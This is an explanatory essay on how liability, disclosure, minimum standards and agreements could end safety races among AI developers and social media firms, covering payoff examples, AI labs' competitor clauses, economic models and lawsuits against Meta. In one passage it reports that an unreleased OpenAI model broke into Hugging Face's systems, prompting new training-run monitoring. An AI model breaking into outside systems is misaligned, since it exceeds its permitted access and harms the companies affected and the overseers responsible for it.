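# How Laws Could End Races to the Bottom Among AI and Social Media Developers

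## Why competing developers cut safety, and how a law can change the payoff

A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm lowers its safety effort because its rivals might lower theirs, leaving the public or everyone worse off. Critics of American corporate law used the phrase in the 1970s about states that loosened their rules to attract incorporations. People now apply it to AI and social media. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete to release the stronger model first, and safety testing takes time. Social media companies compete for attention, and the features that keep teenagers online longest may also do the most harm.

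Lawmakers can make firms pay for harm, require them to publish what they know, ban the worst conduct for all firms at once, inspect products before release, or let competitors agree to slow down. Which of these could work depends on what a firm gains by cutting safety, as a small example with invented numbers can show.

### Two firms and four outcomes

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a safety bill for frontier developers, gives a simple example of how competition shortens testing. Company A tests its model for six months. Company B tests for three, launches first and takes customers from A. Company A then tests its next model for only three months, and later models for two months and then one.

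Now put profits on it, in arbitrary units. Each firm either takes care or rushes.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by taking care. If B rushes, A earns 3 by rushing and 1 by taking care. Rushing pays 2 more either way, so A rushes. B faces the same figures and does the same, and each ends up with 3 when both could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody in it has to be reckless or stupid: a manager who sees exactly where the race leads still earns more by joining it. (Economists have built richer models with more firms and more uncertainty, which the next section takes up.)

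The figure that matters for the law is the 2, the reward for rushing.

### What each legal tool does to the numbers

The first option is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Suppose a firm that rushes expects to pay 3 in damages. If its rival takes care, the firm now earns 5 by rushing and 6 by taking care. If its rival rushes, it earns nothing by rushing and 1 by taking care. Taking care therefore earns more whatever the rival does, and this holds for any expected penalty above 2. Once both firms take care, they earn 6 each and pay no damages, compared with the 3 each they would earn if both rushed without liability.

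The expected penalty is the award multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it. If every rushed release causes harm but only half of those harms lead to payment, the award has to exceed 4 to produce an expected penalty above 2. If only one rushed release in ten causes harm, and half of those cases end in payment, the award has to exceed 40. For rare and very large harms, the necessary award can exceed what the company owns, and raising it beyond that point adds no deterrence.

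Much also depends on what the victim has to prove. Negligence makes a firm liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies however careful the firm was. Suppose an accident costs 10 and follows 30% of rushed releases and 5% of careful ones. Under strict liability, a rushing firm expects to pay 3 and a careful firm 0.5, a gap of 2.5. Under negligence, the careful firm pays nothing, so the gap is 3. In theory, either gap is large enough to deter rushing. But under negligence a court has to judge whether the firm was careful, and if it wrongly excuses half of the rushed releases, the gap falls to 1.5 and rushing becomes profitable again. A court applying strict liability doesn't have to make that judgment, though the victim must still show that the product caused the harm.

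A negligence claim also needs a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. If a court finds no duty, the defendant is not liable for negligence, even if it was careless. Legislatures can also write a duty of care into a statute and give a regulator power to enforce it before anyone gets hurt.

A disclosure law makes firms publish or report information about risks, tests or incidents. This changes the figures in the table only if readers act on the information, as when customers switch firms, investors sell their shares or regulators open a case. If customers move business worth 3 from a firm that rushes alone to its careful rival, the rushing firm earns 5 and the rival 4, and care becomes the better choice for both. If they move business worth only 1, the firms earn 7 and 2, and rushing remains the better choice. When both firms rush,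 customers who learn of it have no careful firm to switch to, so a firm thinking of slowing down first has to believe that customers will notice and follow.

A minimum standard sets a level of safety that every firm must meet by law, which removes the option to rush and leaves each firm with a payoff of 6. Pre-release review, which requires a model to pass testing or get approval before users can access it, is one way to enforce the standard without waiting for an accident. If the standard binds A but not B, perhaps because B operates abroad, A gets the worst outcome in the table. Weak enforcement also undermines the standard. A fine of 4 with a one-in-four chance of detection is an expected penalty of only 1, so firms will still rush.

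Bores offers cybersecurity as a precedent. New York imposed security requirements on financial institutions in 2017 and on any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019. The attorney general has sued firms that fell short, and the financial industry did not move to Delaware. This is decent evidence that minimum requirements need not drive an industry away, but weaker evidence that they made data safer, since Bores gives no count of breaches before and after.

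Firms could also agree to be careful. In this example, each gets 6 if both are careful and 3 if both rush, but a firm can get 8 by cheating while its rival is careful. The agreement therefore needs a way to detect and punish cheating. Suppose the firms meet again at every release, and if one cheats, its rival rushes from then on. A cheater gains 2 once, then loses 3 at every later release. A firm will keep its word if it values each release at least 40% as much as the one before. If the rival needs two releases to notice, the figure rises to about 63%, so slow detection makes the agreement harder to sustain. Later punishment also won't deter a firm that expects one release to win it the whole market. Competition law may forbid the agreement unless the firms have an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make agreements that the law might otherwise bar.

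### When the firms prefer the race

Suppose instead that both firms earn 7 when both rush, rather than 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. Rushing is still the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, but both firms now prefer this outcome to the one where neither rushes and each earns 6. If the public loses 10 when both rush, the firms gain 2 in total compared with neither rushing, but the firms and the public together lose 8.

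Economists call this kind of loss an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction, so the firm that causes it does not pay for it. When the payoff was 3, the firms were trapped and would have welcomed a law that got them out, but at 7 they are comfortable, and only people outside the race want it to stop.

Every tool that needs the firms' consent fails here, including voluntary pledges. An agreement to take care would lower each firm's payoff by 1, so neither will sign one, and an antitrust exemption would only permit an agreement they do not want. Disclosure is much less effective when the people harmed are not customers, because they cannot respond by buying from someone else. It then works only through regulators, courts and voters. A minimum standard still makes both firms take care, but they will lobby against it.

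Liability can still work here, but the penalty must be larger. When its rival is careful, a firm still gains 2 by rushing. When its rival rushes, it gains 6, because it earns 7 by rushing too and only 1 by slowing down alone. A penalty of 3 will therefore keep two careful firms careful, but it won't stop two firms that are already rushing, since each earns 4 after the penalty and would earn 1 by slowing down alone. Only a penalty above 6 gives a firm reason to slow down while its rival keeps rushing. The smaller penalty still helps, because the firms would now rather both be careful (earning 6 each) than both rush (earning 4 each), which gives them a reason to want an agreement or a common standard.

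Real industries mix the two cases. An AI accident bad enough to shut down the whole sector would hurt every developer, which resembles the trap, while a social media feed that deprives adolescents of sleep but earns its owner money is more like the comfortable race. A company can be in both situations at once, over different harms, and may sincerely ask for one law while fighting another.

### Clauses tied to what rivals do

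AI developers' safety frameworks are the best evidence of whether competition really pushes them to cut safety or whether they just find it convenient to say so. In these written policies, each developer explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under its "Marginal risk" section, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

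Those limits are real, but the clause still lets the least careful developer set the level towards which OpenAI may move, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold. The clause dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework that contains it. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as having critical cyberattack abilities. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework to codify the company's newer practices as work in progress.

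Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training matched the capabilities of one that needed stronger security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic would pause the training. But a footnote said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then say so openly and press the US government to regulate.

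In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. In the current text, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from a more demanding list of measures it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. It made this change because of what rivals might do, which is close to the definition of a race to the bottom. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

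Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards when it made the change. It gave up commitments to future safeguards, above all a level of security meant to stop governments from stealing its models. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the old pledge gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They say Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were lax, but now starts from a lower one that it raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They worry that other companies will treat the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

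Under an appendix to the new policy, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay its own models until it can. In the table, if B knows that A will copy whatever B does, B is choosing between 6 each for care and 3 each for rushing, so it picks care. A credible promise to match can therefore end the trap without any law. But the firm making the promise has to be able to see what its rival does, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. And if both firms get 7 instead of 3 when they both rush, two firms that match each other will rush.

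None of this proves that a developer has released a less safe model because of a competitor. A company that wanted looser rules for its own reasons would also cite its rivals. Other evidence also suggests that competition has reduced safety, but doesn't prove it. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for a coordinated slowdown, which cites "intense competitive pressure".

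The cost of safety is easier to estimate. After one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. It had not been running on the model that broke in. A developer that bears this cost while its rivals do not is the careful firm in the table's top right corner.

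### The short-video feed

Social media companies have had a similar race. TikTok grew with an endless feed of short videos that starts playing immediately and selects each clip based on what the viewer has watched. Instagram launched Reels in August 2020, Snapchat launched Spotlight that November, and YouTube brought Shorts to the United States in March 2021.

Copying a popular product is ordinary competition, and the copying alone does not show that the feeds hurt anyone. But in 2022 Meta, which owns Instagram, told investors that Reels earned less advertising revenue per minute than its older formats and was taking time away from them. Meta expanded Reels anyway as TikTok drew users away, which looks like the trap. By late 2023 Meta said that Reels no longer reduced its overall revenue. In the terms of the example, the payoff when everyone rushes had risen from something like 3 towards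 7, which removed much of the reason a platform might have had to welcome a truce.

### Can markets reward safety instead?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push others to adopt it. His main example is hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If this is right, the people around a firm already lower the table's payoff for rushing by more than 2.

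Some evidence supports this argument. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks later served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Developers also drew on one another's frameworks. OpenAI notes in its footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

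But the frameworks spread slowly, with Meta publishing its own 17 months after Anthropic. Companies mostly adopted paperwork, which costs little compared with delaying a model. Anthropic's promise to keep up with better practice elsewhere is limited in the same way. The company will make a significant effort to match a rival's improvement if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, and it "will not necessarily delay" a model to do so.

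A costlier test came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause on the general release of new advanced models. The example implies that a firm that slows down alone will suffer, but Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

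That is weak evidence against the simplest form of the pessimistic story, because it covers one morning's trading in a stock listed less than two weeks earlier, amid rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have liked the caution. They may also have concluded that a company able to wait six weeks must be well ahead, and a leader loses little from a short delay. The loss in the table comes later, when a rival's product takes the customers.

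Amodei grants that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

The larger difficulty is that buyers reward only the safety they can see and benefit from. A coding assistant that deletes files loses customers within days, but a model that makes it slightly easier for a stranger to build a weapon may lose none, and it takes only one developer outside the race to the top to release it. Amodei does not claim that the race to the top is enough, and calls the race to the bottom "very real". The same essay proposes legislation, and comparing one of its rules with what Anthropic will do voluntarily gives a rough measure of the competitive pressure. Amodei wants a waiting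 period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try 14 days on its own, with no law holding its rivals to the same rule.

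## What economic models predict about competition and safety rules

The two-firm example assumed its payoffs, including the reward of 2 for rushing. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which that reward depends on more basic factors, such as how close the rivals are or how much of the market the first firm keeps. In several of these models, competition pushes firms to take more risk than is good for any of them. But competition can also make firms too slow, and a weak safety rule can leave products less safe than no rule at all.

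### Close races are the dangerous ones

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins and takes everything. The winner's safety level equals the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

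If the teams know each other's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead to be sure of winning. If it leads by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, the second team can win with a level just under 0.1, and would rather do that than lose. More teams make the race closer. When capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 33% to 17%.

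Knowing more about rivals' progress also raises the risk. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of one half. Once both capabilities are public, a team that is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead, so the leader has to cut safety too, and the average safety level falls to one third.

In this model, information about rivals' progress is harmful, but a promise to match their safety practices works only if a firm can see those practices. The model also has only one race and one prize, so a second-place firm cannot make money or learn from the winner's mistakes.

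### Releasing too early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, two firms each have an AI product that may be safe or unsafe, and each decides whether to release it now or wait one period. A safe product earns a profit for as long as it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm then withdraws it and is liable for part of the damage. A firm that waits can test its product privately. The test detects an unsafe product with some probability and never flags a safe one.

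Firms rush to gain market share. If one firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after its rival enters. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data that improves the AI model, AI that helps build its own successor, and customers' difficulty in switching.

Some numbers show how the race starts. Suppose a safe product with the market to itself earns 100 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 100, and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Tests are perfect, and a firm that goes first keeps 90% of the market. Firms that release together split the gains and losses. Early release then loses 10 on average in the first period (45 minus 55), and waiting would reveal just as much at no cost. The paper's formulas give these expected profits over the two periods:

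| | Products share the same flaws | Flaws are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wait** | 22.5 each | 34.9 each |
| **Both release early** | 17.5 each | 29.9 each |
| **One releases early, one waits** | 30.5 for the early firm, 4.5 for the other | 33.0 for the early firm, 26.8 for the other |

When the products share the same flaws, each firm earns more by releasing early, no matter what its rival does. It earns 30.5 instead of 22.5 if the rival waits, and 17.5 instead of 4.5 if the rival releases early. The result is again a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release early and each earns 17.5, although each would earn 22.5 if both waited.

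When the flaws are unrelated, a firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because its payoff is 34.9 from waiting and 33.0 from releasing. A firm that expects its rival to release will also release, because its payoff is then 29.9 from releasing and 26.8 from waiting. Either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm believes about the other. Choi and colleagues call the worse outcome, in which both firms release, a race driven by fear of missing out.

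Similarity between products makes the race more likely because going first benefits a developer only if the rival's product is also safe. If it is unsafe, the rival never enters the market, so the developer has no competitor. In this example, each product has a 45% chance of being safe. Both are safe 45% of the time if they share the same flaws, but only about 20% of the time if their flaws are unrelated. This matters for AI because many products are built on a few general-purpose models and their makers use similar methods.

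The size of the first firm's advantage matters at least as much. If that firm keeps 60% of the market instead of 90%, both firms prefer to wait, even when their products share every flaw.

The result requires only that early release lose money on average in its first period, so the chance of catastrophe need not be as high as 55%. If an unsafe product cost its maker nine times what a safe one earned, a risk just above 10% would be enough.

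These figures include only the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues show that the public is also better off if both firms wait rather than race, when a catastrophe would do enough damage and the two periods matter about equally.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

The same model can produce the opposite problem, in which both firms wait even though both would earn more by releasing early. Suppose the products share the same flaws, the risk is 60%, tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each earns 6.9. If both release early, each earns 10. If only one releases early, it earns 4 and the firm that waited earns 16.

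Each firm now does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 6.9 instead of a possible 10. Early release is an experiment that loses 20 on average in the first period, and the rival learns exactly as much from the result as the firm that ran it. Each firm therefore wants to free-ride, benefiting from the experiment without sharing the loss.

Choi and colleagues count this as a distortion because the firms lose profit, but the public may not lose. Under their welfare formula, early release is better in this example only if the harm from the catastrophe is less than about 1.2 times the combined value of one period of safe use to the firms and their customers. For disasters on the scale that OpenAI's safety framework covers, the firms' reluctance to release early would probably be a good thing.

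As the risk rises, the model first predicts premature release, then excessive delay, and finally no early release at all, which is the right outcome at that level of risk. If an unsafe product costs as much as a safe one earns and both periods count equally, this final stage begins at a risk of about 73%. The effect of better testing is less simple. It makes waiting more attractive to each firm, but it also removes the best justification for releasing early, which is that only real use will reveal the flaws, so a release that was a sensible experiment under poor tests can become reckless once tests improve.

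Both results assume that one period of use reveals whether a product is safe, and that its maker can then withdraw it. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, after publishing them. And if a flaw takes ten years to appear, a rival that waits six months will not learn about it. Choi and colleagues also let firms choose only when to release a product and leave spending on safety to future work, so their model covers releasing too early but not the other ways a firm can cut safety.

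### Taxes, liability and a smaller prize

A government could tax early release. In the example where the products share the same flaws, a firm gains 8 by releasing early if its rival waits, and 13 if its rival releases early too. As with the penalty in the two-firm example, only a tax above the larger gain, 13, stops a race that has already begun.

The tax is harder to set than this example suggests, because the right amount depends on what the firms believe. If they put the risk at 40% instead of 55%, a firm gains 44 by releasing early while its rival waits, and a tax of 13 is too small to deter it. Economists call a charge for the harm a firm does to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), whose work Choi and colleagues summarise, find that the standard version cannot produce the best outcome for AI because regulators cannot observe developers' beliefs.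 They propose separate rules for experiments and for public release, which is closer to pre-release review than to a tax. Their model has no rival firms, so it does not show how a race would change the result.

Choi and colleagues start with liability. They conclude that a firm should pay for the same fraction of the harm from an unsafe product as it keeps of the benefit from a safe one. If the firm keeps a quarter of the benefit and customers receive the rest, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would discourage useful products, because the firm receives only part of the benefit.

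This rule aligns the two firms' combined interests with the public's, but each firm can still gain at the other's expense by going first. A larger penalty can prevent that too. In the example with shared flaws, raising the cost of a catastrophe to the firm from 100 to 150 is just enough to make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. However, liability that high may also keep some worthwhile products off the market.

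Choi and colleagues prefer to reduce the reward for being first and to make the technologies less alike. They suggest public support for AI models with downloadable weights, which gives customers alternatives to the leader, and more computing power for academic researchers. The two aims can conflict, because a free model that hundreds of companies build on weakens the leader but also gives all those companies the same flaws. Choi and colleagues concede that governments may have little control over either factor, and say that direct rules such as the EU's AI Act may then be justified.

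### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Most AI products have at least two makers, so lawmakers must choose which of them a direct rule binds. A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model, and another company adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask what happens when a minimum standard applies to one of these companies or to both. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026.

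The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety. The application company then adds to that investment, and the two share the revenue. Although they are partners, each has a reason to leave the safety work to the other. The full model also includes performance, but safety alone is enough to show the mechanism.

Laufer and colleagues work through a simple case in which two companies evenly split revenue equal to the product's final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes, so 0.25 units cost 0.0625 and 0.5 units cost 0.25. With no rule, each company contributes 0.25, because any more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue and keeps 0.1875 after costs.

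Now a regulator requires the application company to sell nothing with a safety level below 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, so the rule looks harmless. But consider what the developer can now do:

1. It contributes nothing to safety.
2. The application company must supply the whole 0.4 or leave the market. Supplying it costs 0.16 and brings in 0.20, so the company stays, with a profit of 0.04.
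3. The developer receives 0.20 and has no safety costs. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it prefers this outcome.

Safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 because of a rule that the product already met. Without the rule, the developer would not have gained by contributing nothing, because the application company would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer would have earned 0.125. With the rule, the developer can leave the safety work to its partner, knowing that the law will make the partner do it.

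In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires if it applies only to the application company. The table compares such a standard with other rules, using the same costs and even split.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
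| 0.4 on the application company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 on the application company | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the application company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, where a standard applies to both companies, safety is double what it was with no rule, and each company earns more. A simple promise could not have achieved this. If the developer contributed 0.5 on trust, the application company would do best by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with 0.13. The developer can predict this, so it would not contribute that much. A rule that binds both companies prevents this shortfall, so both should be willing to support it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

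A strict standard on the application company alone can also raise safety. A standard of 1.0 produces a product as safe as the one in the last row, but it leaves the application company with no profit, and any further cost would drive the company out of the market. The developer gains under every rule in the table that binds only the application company. This gives a large developer a selfish reason to argue that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models.

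Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard on the application company will backfire whenever costs rise roughly as they do in this example and both companies would have invested in safety and performance without a rule. Letting the companies renegotiate how they share revenue does not prevent this. Simulations of 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares showed backfiring under each of three standard theories of bargaining.

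But a proof that some standard backfires does not show that most do, or that the damage is large. In the case Laufer and colleagues solve with a renegotiated split, a standard of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

The result depends most on whether customers pay for safety. If they don't, companies provide none without a rule, so a standard can't reduce it. The warning that standards can reduce safety therefore applies to a medical tool that hospitals will reject if it makes mistakes. It applies much less to harms to third parties, which buyers may never have paid to prevent.

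The economic model also treats one unit of safety from the developer as equal to one unit from its partner. Laufer's own account of the research, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* in Fast Company Middle East, gives reason to doubt this, because an application company cannot easily find weaknesses it inherits from the general-purpose AI model. Laufer compares regulating only application companies to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers. If application companies miss weaknesses that only the developer could have caught, the loss from a careless developer is greater than the economic model implies. The economic model also assumes that adapting an AI model never makes it less safe, though the paper cites experiments in which it did.

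### Cheaper products and worse ones

Governments also try to help customers by making companies compete harder. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models what this does when two application companies buy from the same developer. The developer sets one price for training its model on a company's own data and another for each use of the trained model. The two companies decide how much data to use, which determines the quality of their products, and then set their prices.

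Stronger price competition can leave customers worse off. Suppose an improvement would bring in 10 new customers and the company makes 5 on each, so the improvement is worth 50. If a price war cuts the margin to 2, the improvement is worth only 20, and a company that would have to spend 30 on it will no longer make it. The developer responds by making training cheaper, which encourages some improvements. But when computing and data preparation are cheap, this response is too weak, and customers lose more from lower quality than they gain from lower prices. As computing costs fall, a policy of promoting price competition can therefore go from helping customers to hurting them.

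Competition over quality always helps customers in this model. Governments can encourage it by making quality easier to judge. Qian and colleagues point to the US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" that did not perform as claimed. Such policies raise the developer's profit and lower the profits of the application companies, which sell to the public, so the application companies are more likely to resist them.

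The paper also examines subsidies for computing power, which several Chinese cities offer. The subsidies always improve quality, but the gain to customers exceeds the cost to the government only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy is not too generous.

In this model, quality means whatever customers notice and pay for. That can include safety, such as whether a legal assistant invents court cases. When it does, a price war can erode safety and better information can protect it. The model does not account for harm to people other than customers.

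### What it would take to test them

None of these papers fits its model to data on real developers. They show that an outcome can follow from a set of assumptions, but not how often it happens or whether it is happening now. Laufer says the backfiring model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

Small changes in the missing numbers can reverse the advice. In the example built on the model by Choi and colleagues, the race depends on whether the first firm keeps 90% of the market or 60%, and nobody has a reliable figure for frontier AI. Choi and colleagues cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data may be weaker where rivals can obtain similar data or where additional data soon does little to improve a model.

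Choi and colleagues model competing developers who cannot spend more on safety. Laufer and colleagues let companies choose how much to spend on it, but their model has only one developer. If several developers competed to supply the same application company, that company could refuse to buy from one that had stopped investing in safety, and the backfiring might shrink or disappear. Laufer and colleagues leave this kind of competition to later research.

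Researchers could check the models' main prediction. Developers should spend less on safety after a weak rule for application companies takes effect, and more after a well-chosen rule for both developers and application companies. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both kinds of company, so it could provide a test if researchers can find out what developers spent before the rules applied to them.

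## Lawsuits over addictive social media design

In the United States, judges and juries set liability case by case, whereas economic models treat it as a number that a government can set. Social media companies faced almost no liability for decades, mainly because Section 230, a 1996 provision, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have gotten around this protection by suing over how companies design their apps. In March 2026 they won two jury verdicts against Meta, and in August most American states settled with the company for up to $17.1 billion.

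### From user posts to product design

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels you on Facebook, you can sue the user but usually not Meta. According to Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, legislators passed the law after a defamation case made them fear that a lawsuit over one user's post could destroy a whole platform. The protection has since covered nearly everything users do, including drug sales and incitement.

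The way around Section 230 began with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which arose from a 2017 car crash in Wisconsin. Three young men died when their car left the road at more than 100 miles per hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. Parents sued Snap for negligent design, saying that many users expected the app to reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but a federal appeals court reinstated it. The court reasoned that Snap, like any manufacturer, had a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted. It did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

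*Lemmon* was an easy case in one respect, because Snap created the filter and it was just as dangerous whatever the photo showed. An endless feed is harder to separate from the posts in it. In 2023, two California judges, each managing a large group of lawsuits, disagreed about endless feeds.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated cases in California's state courts, allowed negligence claims over endless scroll and similar features. She accepted that such features could harm a child regardless of which posts they delivered. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers runs the federal multidistrict litigation, which puts similar lawsuits from around the country before one judge. She asked of each alleged defect whether a company could fix it without changing how it publishes users' posts. A company could do so by adding better parental controls, stronger age checks and an easier way to delete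 an account, so she allowed those claims. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks. In 2024 she put similar limits on the states' claims of unfair conduct, but let the states argue that Meta had deceived the public.

Plaintiffs could therefore ask a state jury to find endless scroll negligent, while in federal court they had to rely more on what the companies had hidden. (Families have since brought design claims against makers of AI chatbots too.)

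### Kaley's case

A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, brought the first individual case to reach a jury. She said that she had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine, and that she had become addicted, which worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as the defendants.

Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, built much of the case on internal documents. He told jurors about Project Myst, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. By his account, the survey found that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially prone to compulsive use, and that parental supervision made little difference. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in person, and jurors did not find his testimony credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark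 Trial*.

After a five-week trial, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed a week later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

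Kaley's was a bellwether trial, a test case whose result helps both sides value the remaining cases. The next Los Angeles bellwether did not get past jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October, and Snap ended the trial by settling with two plaintiffs on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. So lawyers still have only one jury's valuation of an individual injury to work from.

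### New Mexico's case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 and has won twice on different legal grounds. In March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's law against unfair practices 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation.

The other ground was public nuisance, a claim over harm to a whole community. *Unfriended*, a note in the *Southern California Law Review*, explains that school districts used this claim against the e-cigarette maker Juul, in litigation that produced a $1.7 billion settlement, before turning to social media. In August 2026 the New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its apps for longer. The judge found that these features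 had contributed to depression, eating disorders and suicide risk, and had put pressure on schools and the state's mental health system. Meta must pay $567 million, of which $420 million is for treatment and most of the rest is for screening and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

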